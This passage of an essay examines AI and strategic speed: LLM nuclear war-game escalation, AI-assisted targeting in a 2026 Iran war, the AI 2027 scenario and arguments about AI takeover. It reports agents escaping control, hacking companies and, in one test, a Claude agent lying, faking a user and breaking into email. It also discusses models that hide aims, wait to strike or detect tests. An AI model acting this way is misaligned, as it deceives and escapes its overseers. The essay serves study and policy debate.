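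The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a side could win the game by gaining enough of it. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on LessWrong, also objects to the random accidents, which could only make an action more aggressive and which caused two of the three full-scale nuclear wars. In those two cases GPT-5.2 had chosen less extreme actions, though one was a final nuclear warning and the other was the series of battlefield strikes.

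The prompts also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, failing to strike first meant "certain destruction", and in another, backing down would cause allies to defect. Payne replies that the same prompts produced very different behaviour, from Claude's steady escalation to GPT-5.2's restraint. This is good evidence that the prompts didn't dictate everything, but it does less to support the finding that no model ever conceded, since all three had the same reasons not to.

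*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check with a simpler test in which there is no territory to win. Eight models chose between fixed options in expert-written scenarios involving real rather than invented countries. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23% of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and the model that chose nuclear use most often did so only 1.9% of the time. Three of the models chose nuclear options more often when the prompt included added sentences about a threat to the nation's survival and a possible nuclear strike. When the researchers asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, so a single run is weak evidence of what a model would advise.

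Critics can also object that simulations have no real casualties, though the same is true of human war games. In an earlier study, described by Stanford HAI, the researchers told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences, but a model may not treat such a statement as true. Payne's study has a more serious limitation. No people played, so the results can't show whether the models were better or worse strategists than human leaders.

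In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) accepts the objection that nobody would give a chatbot control of nuclear weapons, but points out that AI is starting to advise human strategists. An adviser that never suggests a concession could narrow a leader's choices even without formal authority.

### Speed in the war on Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tested AI planning tools on a much larger scale. Palantir's Maven Smart System combined intelligence from many sources to identify and rank targets. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Anthropic's Claude provided an additional layer of reasoning within Maven. American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded them, said AI had cut some processes from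 hours or days to seconds.

Whether this speed brought success depends on how one defines success. Cooper said the United States had met its military objectives in under 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. Turse (2026), in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, argued in June that the president had achieved none of his stated goals. Both could be right, since an army can destroy its targets without achieving its government's goals.

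The later course of the war supports Turse more than Cooper. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that almost nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces and few oil tankers were risking the Strait of Hormuz. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Finding targets faster helped little once few were left and Iran was still fighting.

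Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. He said the targeting systems don't address whether more strikes lead to strategic success. The war suggests that a large advantage in speed doesn't make up for a poor strategy. It is poor evidence that AI can't make good strategy, because people set the war's aims and used Maven to find targets.

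### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor reports 156 civilian deaths, including 120 children, while International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that 123 children died.

Accounts of the cause differ mainly in how much they blame the software. Press reports citing American officials mention outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. International Business Times UK adds that an unreleased Pentagon review reportedly pointed to cuts in the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) traces the error to a military record that nobody had properly updated after the site changed.

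The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, so outsiders can't tell whether Maven recommended the school as a target, how long anyone spent checking it, or whether a slower staff would have caught the mistake. If the record was wrong, someone would have had to compare it with recent pictures or act on a warning, because rereading it for another hour would not have helped.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. AI that copies existing procedures can repeat this kind of error faster. People also make fatal mistakes under time pressure without AI. In 1988 the overwhelmed crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

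### How a fast opponent crowds out review

Suppose an enemy moves its missile launchers every ten minutes. A staff that takes 19 minutes to make a plan will always be too late. If software makes the plan in one minute, officers have up to nine minutes to examine it and act on it. But if the enemy gets similar software and starts moving its launchers every two minutes, officers have only one minute. Faster software could save less than another minute, so the easiest step left to cut is the officers' review.

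Each side has a reason to make that cut even if both would be safer with slower decisions. The vending-machine agents faced a similar problem when they undercut one another's prices. The pressure is greater in war, because a side that stops to check may lose its forces before it can use them.

Large numbers of targets have the same effect even when the enemy is slow. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. With 50 reviewers working around the clock, one person could spend 72 minutes on each target, but with five reviewers that falls to seven minutes. The public accounts don't give the number of reviewers in the Iran war, and staff may have examined many targets before it began. Still, Feldstein described the time available for review as "exceedingly small".

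Good software can also make people less careful. If 97% of its plans are sound, as with the best tool in DASH, an officer who approves everything will be right just as often, and careful checking will usually seem like a waste of time. But with 1,000 plans a day, that officer would approve about 30 bad ones daily.

Acting quickly is less risky when a mistake is easy to undo. The Washington Institute reports that an American general credited AI with cutting the time needed to send threat warnings to aircraft from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A false warning may send a pilot on a detour, but nobody can reverse a strike on a school. Commanders could automate warnings and still insist on a fresh check of every building before a strike, though the delay would put them at a disadvantage against a fast enemy.

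Using another AI model as the reviewer would save time, but that model might also behave differently under time pressure. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 typically escalated as far as moving nuclear weapons forward when there was no deadline, and as far as threatening to destroy cities when there was one.

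## The AI 2027 scenario and the takeover arguments that depend on speed

A fast enemy can leave officers too little time to check their software's plans. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes the same lack of time among the people who oversee AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors wrote it as a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, with predictions specific enough to be proved wrong.

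### Two endings

In the story, OpenBrain uses AI agents to speed up its own programming. By March 2027 its model Agent-3 writes code better than any person, and the company runs 200,000 copies of it. Agent-4 follows in September and is better than people at research too. Its 300,000 copies think about 50 times as fast as a person, so each does roughly a year of thinking in a week.

OpenBrain's staff gradually lose track of what the models are planning. Early models reason in English, which people can read. From Agent-3 on, the models reason in long strings of numbers, because this makes them more capable. OpenBrain then has to rely on Agent-3 to monitor Agent-4, but Agent-3 can't follow Agent-4's reasoning either. Training has rewarded Agent-4 for getting results and looking honest, and Agent-4 has ended up with aims of its own, which it plans to build into its successor, Agent-5.

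In October, researchers find evidence of this and someone leaks it to the press. A Chinese project that stole an earlier model is close behind. A committee of executives and officials has to choose between slowing down to investigate and carrying on, and the story splits into one branch for each choice.

If the committee carries on, Agent-5 wins the government's trust and agrees with its Chinese counterpart on a joint successor, Consensus-1, which both governments accept as the guardian of a peace deal. People help build robot factories for it, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. If the committee slows down, it shuts off Agent-4 and goes back to models that reason in readable English. The government gives OpenBrain other American companies' chips to keep it ahead of China. People survive, but a small committee ends up controlling a superintelligence, an AI far better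 than people at nearly everything.

### Grading the predictions for 2025

The forecasters checked their own predictions in February 2026. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. They raised the pace estimate to about 75% in a note added in July 2026.

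| | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, but scores on the software test were far behind, rising from 72% to 74.5% instead of the predicted 85%. The forecasters also found that they had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025.

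The overall figure depends on how one combines the results. Averaging over categories gives between 58% and 66%, while counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace in the forecasters' original model but only 0.66 times the pace in their published graph. The two ratios differ because the graph contained an error.

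In the AI 2027 scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 75%, between roughly August 2027 and the end of 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought even the 65% dates were slightly too early, because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. By November, they were again forecasting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

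Kokotajlo has a good record with this kind of forecast. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026 has held up surprisingly well. In 2022, by contrast, a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. But the predictions for 2025 concern benchmarks, money and chips. A forecaster could get all of these right and still be wrong about whether a model like Agent-4 would have hidden aims or could act on them.

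### Four premises

Without its characters and dates, the ending in which the committee carries on depends on four claims:

1. AI systems come to plan better than people do, including people with AI tools.
2. Some of these systems have long-term aims that conflict with human ones.
3. The change is too fast for people to notice the conflict and correct it.
4. The systems' lead is large enough to give them a decisive strategic advantage.

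If all four claims are true, AI takes over, but moderate doubts about each one add up. Someone who gives every claim a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion only a 24% chance. At 90% each, the conclusion has a 66% chance. People who agree on most of the details can therefore reach very different estimates of the danger.

### Better planners with other aims

Bostrom defends the claim about planning with his idea of strategising as a superpower. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) defend it by arguing that nothing makes progress stop at the human level. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction that Yudkowsky and Soares helped to write, uses Go as its main example. Within about a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never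 losing one against the best.

Go is a favourable example for AI because its rules are exact. Barak and Edelman raise the strongest objection, which is that people will have AI tools too and that foresight has limits. Defenders reply that a small advantage in foresight can be enough, and that the tools may not be trustworthy. A tool one generation behind may be useless for judging its successor even if it is excellent for business. In *AI 2027*, for example, OpenBrain's best tool for understanding Agent-4 is Agent-3, which isn't good enough.

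The argument that an AI system's aims would conflict with ours starts from training. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in Toronto in November 2026 that a system can give answers people like without pursuing the goals they intended (Field, 2026, *‘Sock puppets’*). Bensinger and colleagues go further and think a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals.

Critics answer that developers choose what they train. Most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but cars still work because engineers don't arrange the parts at random. Defenders can reply that an engineer sees at once when a car won't start, while a model with the wrong aims may behave perfectly in every test. Neither side can settle this without a reliable way to identify a model's aims.

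The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has defended the worry about AI takeover at length, points out that an AI's aims must also extend past the time a takeover would take. An AI that must fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from taking over the world unless it can do so in that time. More systems would therefore have a reason to attempt a quick takeover than a slow one. If seizing control took a month, an AI that managed the Danish bicycle company for this year's profit would still have time to benefit. If it took twenty years, only an AI that cared about results more than twenty years away would have a reason to start.

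Carlsmith regards this as a weak point in the classic arguments. Companies will want agents that work towards results a year ahead, which gives developers a reason to build systems with year-long aims but not systems that care about the next century.

### Would weaker systems give a warning?

Yudkowsky has long thought that the change could happen too fast for anyone to correct it, and *AI 2027* shows how that might happen inside one company. The best objection is that dangerous ability won't arrive all at once. Early systems with bad aims would be clumsy enough to get caught when they tried to cheat, escape or steal, and people would have time to react before any system was good enough to succeed.

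Events in 2026 strongly support this objection. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res [Soares's username] and Sabien, 2026), an anniversary post that shares its title with Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, recounts how AI agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. In July they hacked other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

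Field gives Christiano's account of another incident, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. When the people who maintained the code got in the way, the agent lied to them, created a fake user who argued that the request was reasonable, and broke into a maintainer's email. This is a strategy in the full sense, since the agent anticipated what people would think and tried to change it, though it failed to stay hidden.

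The warnings came slowly. OpenAI disclosed the problem only at the end of July, about two months after it began, and outsiders learned in August that it was worse than the company had implied. At the rate METR measures, the time horizon of the best models grows by nearly half in two months. Still, Downes (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the Hugging Face incident prompted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to call in September for slower progress. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

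The reply to the objection, which goes back to Bostrom, is that a more capable system would wait. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at *s*, a failed one at *f* and continued cooperation at *c*. If it weighs these in the ordinary way, it should try only when its chance of success *p* satisfies

*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f* > *c*, that is, *p* > (*c* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

If an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed attempt at 0 and cooperation at 60, it will cooperate until its chance of success passes 60%. Its overseers will see the same helpful behaviour whether that chance is 20% or 59%. Good behaviour by an AI that could not take over is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave if it could.

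Under the formula, people can also make takeover less attractive by making cooperation more valuable to the AI. If cooperation is worth 90 to the AI, it needs a 90% chance of success before it attempts a takeover. Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI takeover assumes a system that could succeed very easily and in many ways. For weaker systems, the decision also depends on the value of peaceful work, how bad failure would be and any reluctance to lie or do harm.

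Waiting also requires a system to judge its own chances well, and many systems will be taking the risk. If 50 systems each had an independent 5% chance of making a visible mistake, there would be a 92% chance that at least one would make one. Copies of the same model are not independent, though, and may all decide to wait for the same reason. Developers can make matters worse if they train a model only against the misconduct they catch.

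Rapid progress makes waiting harder for the AI, too. Companies replace their models every few months, so a model that waits to attempt a takeover may be switched off before it acts. In AI 2027, Agent-4 avoids this problem by giving its successor the same aims, which it can do only because people have let it run the AI research.

How long people have to act depends on what counts as too late. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes a visible takeover from an earlier point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. In the bad ending of *AI 2027*, that point comes years before anyone dies, so a government that planned to act at the first sign of violence would miss it.

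### How speed turns a lead into dominance

The advantage a project gains from a lead of a given number of months depends on how fast ability is growing. If two projects follow the same path and ability doubles every *d* months, a project that is *m* months ahead has 2^(*m* ÷ *d*) times the ability of the other.

| Ability doubles every | Advantage with a 3-month lead | Advantage with a 12-month lead |
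|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 10 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 4,096 times |

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Leads this short might let one developer dominate the others if doublings came monthly, but could not if they came yearly. This is why Bostrom connected a fast takeoff with a decisive strategic advantage, and why the race between OpenBrain and its Chinese rival matters so much in Kokotajlo's scenario.

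But "ability" here has no clear unit. METR's measurements suggest that the length of tasks AI systems can finish doubles every 3.6 months, but a system that can finish tasks ten times as long as its rival can doesn't have ten times the power. Ernest Davis raised this objection against Bostrom, and the war on Iran gives it some support, since a great advantage in speed did not bring victory. The table also assumes that rivals can't steal or copy what the leader has.

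In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist Shahin Kaveh (2026) accepts that a superintelligence with bad aims is possible, but complains that extinction scenarios contain tens of thousands of words on computer science and only a few vague paragraphs on how everyone dies. Kaveh argues that moving enough material across the globe to build a civilisation of machines would take a long time, and that someone would probably notice the preparations for an attack everywhere at once. A better chess player can be certain to win without anyone knowing how, but Kaveh says this doesn't carry over to the physical world.

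The scenario partly addresses Kaveh's bottlenecks, because people spend more than two years openly helping Consensus-1 build its factories. An AI could also take control well before it could do without people. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) describes a lecture in which Christiano suggested that an AI might recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government tried to shut it down, the public might not be able to tell whether AI, the government or a technology company was to blame. The bottlenecks are a strong reason to doubt that AI will kill everyone by 2030, but a weaker reason to rule out a loss of control, which needs fewer factories.

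### Takeover without speed

Two other arguments work even if AI improves slowly. In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy describes an AI whose lifespan isn't limited, so it can spend decades earning trust and making itself essential to power grids, finance, health care and government decisions. By the time it acts openly, people can no longer manage without it and resistance would be hopeless.

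This version of the takeover argument doesn't need a sudden jump in ability, and it strengthens the reply that a capable system would wait. But its other assumptions are much stronger. The AI must have goals that extend decades ahead and keep them through every retraining and replacement. It must also stay hidden while researchers get better at examining models and newer AI systems with other goals appear. No AI model has yet stayed in charge of anything for ten years, although waiting is easy for a system that doesn't age.

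Jan Kulveit and colleagues make an argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that does not depend on AI having hidden aims. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to serve them. For example, a state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies can ignore voters more easily than one that relies on income tax.

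People could lose control of the bicycle company without anyone planning it. The manager lets an AI choose suppliers because it gets better prices, then lets it set wages, and after ten years nobody in the firm knows how to do either. A rival that keeps people in charge has higher costs and closes. Each decision makes sense to the person who makes it. When many firms and ministries do the same, people can lose control of the economy even though no AI has tried to take it.

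| Argument | Does AI have to improve fast? | Does AI need conflicting long-term aims? | Does AI have to outplan people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, with the bad ending | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yampolskiy's patient AI | No | Yes, over decades | Yes |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | No | No, it only has to be cheaper or better at most jobs |

One objection to gradual disempowerment is that slow change leaves time to pass laws, share out profits and keep people in key positions. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the institutions that would have to act are themselves changing. Companies that profit from AI can lobby against limits on it, and a country that limits it alone may fall behind. People have sometimes overcome problems like this, as when they restricted child labour, but the workers who demanded those laws could strike, which is a weaker threat when nobody needs their work.

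Some people may also give up control willingly because they expect to lose it anyway, and an AI would not need to outstrategise them. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with an employee of a leading AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. The employee didn't like the idea, but preferred it to extinction and thought superintelligence could no longer be stopped.

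### Christiano's warning of November 2026

Christiano, who is now on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, put the overall risk at 10 to 20% in 2022, but he sounded far more worried in three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would be in charge, and that people who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. He thought the odds were "something like a coin flip" if development went on as fast as possible.

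A week later, speaking as a private citizen, he gave shorter-term figures in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, Patel 2026). He puts the chance of a takeover within a year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers take no precautions that slow them down. He sees perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year on the present course. The figures fit together fairly well, since a coin flip over three years corresponds to about 21% a year if the risk is constant, which is well above 10%.

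Paul Christiano's main short-term worry is that AI is automating its own development, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that METR's study of Anthropic helped change the board member's mind, as did hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic produced in about a month.

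*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises how Christiano thinks a takeover could go. A group of agents inside an AI company gains control of the company and copies itself out. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure of the internet and finally overthrow the American government. This is a larger version of what happened at OpenAI in the summer. The AI would need to outmanoeuvre one company's security staff and then act faster than a government, but it would not need to predict politics years ahead. The scenario is compatible with Christiano's 2022 doubts about extremely deep plans, but he has since become much more worried about speed.

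He also thinks the usual safeguards are weak. Models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, so good test results may be weak evidence of how they will behave later. He gives no current method better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

Christiano wants developers to pause improvements to their training algorithms now, until they can protect them from theft. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. If a company slowed down later because its models looked dangerous, a foreign rival could steal the models or the methods and race ahead. He expects better security to take months, possibly 6 to 12. If there is a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, a company that started work on security today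 might finish too late.

Sceptics dispute the speed more than the direction. Williams, a philosopher, describes a "responsible" scepticism that accepts that AI is improving fast but expects self-improvement to be slower, superintelligence more uneven and the effects on society more gradual. One reason for this scepticism is that predictions of the largest transformation in history within a few years should face a high burden of proof. Williams admits that none of the sceptics' reasons is decisive, so sceptics must allow that people like Christiano may be right.

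Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, objected to treating AI as something like a separate species and compared it to electricity and the internet. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan still considers that framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurs. This exception is important because Christiano fears exactly such a discontinuity. Narayanan adds that no achievement inside a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. Christiano could agree and still worry about a system that takes control of the laboratory.

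Most of the evidence that moved Christiano comes from mathematics and benchmarks, where computers can check the results. Sceptics can point out that AI agents were still losing money with small businesses in the same month. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, accepts that today's models are worse than people at almost everything, but argues that AI research also has many checkable measures of success, so narrow progress there could produce more general ability. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is possible but less likely than not, and worries that some people now treat that possibility as the expected outcome.

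Christiano's percentages are judgements and don't come from a published calculation. A reader who trusts the sceptics more might cut his 10% to 1%. Even that would be a very high risk by the standards of aviation or nuclear power, so much of the case for caution holds at either figure.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

If speed is part of the danger, slowing down is a direct response. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay by the head of Anthropic, called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had begun to slow down, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

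Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable.

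In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for laws that go further, with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. He rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time these measures gain:

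| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, throughout the takeoff | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, from January 2027 | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

Postponing the pretraining delays dangerous abilities much less, by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low. The delay is probably this short because Anthropic's other research continues. If researchers find better algorithms during the six weeks, they can use them when training starts in January, and the resulting AI will be better than if training had started in November.

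Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leaders are a few months apart. This doesn't contradict Lifland's estimate, because a company can give up much of its commercial lead without slowing the field much. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post added that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which could matter more than the delay. Lifland's figures measure only the time gained, so a gain of two days would still matter a great deal if the six weeks of work prevented the theft of a model.

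A waiting period for each new model is useful because, unlike a single delay, it slows fast development proportionally more than slow development. Suppose that each generation of models has to help build the next, and that no work happens while a new model waits. If a generation takes 180 days, a 14-day wait makes it 8% longer. If automation cuts that to 30 days, the same wait makes it 47% longer, and a 90-day wait makes it four times as long. In reality, older models keep working during the wait, so the effect is smaller, as Lifland's estimates suggest.

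Critics doubt that companies can be trusted to restrain themselves. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied to the September essay that Amodei was worried, but not enough to postpone Anthropic's public share sale. Amodei had compared outside monitors to bank examiners, and Karpf answered that examiners are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that Anthropic's standards remain far too low even if it persuades every rival to adopt them. Anthropic had earlier argued, in a statement that Downes quotes, that a pause by one company would mainly change who was ahead.

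Lifland and his colleagues want a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. They think making a superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so the United States would need an agreement with China. They would have the United States use the pause to show that it was serious, then negotiate. If China insisted on racing regardless, they would have American companies resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.
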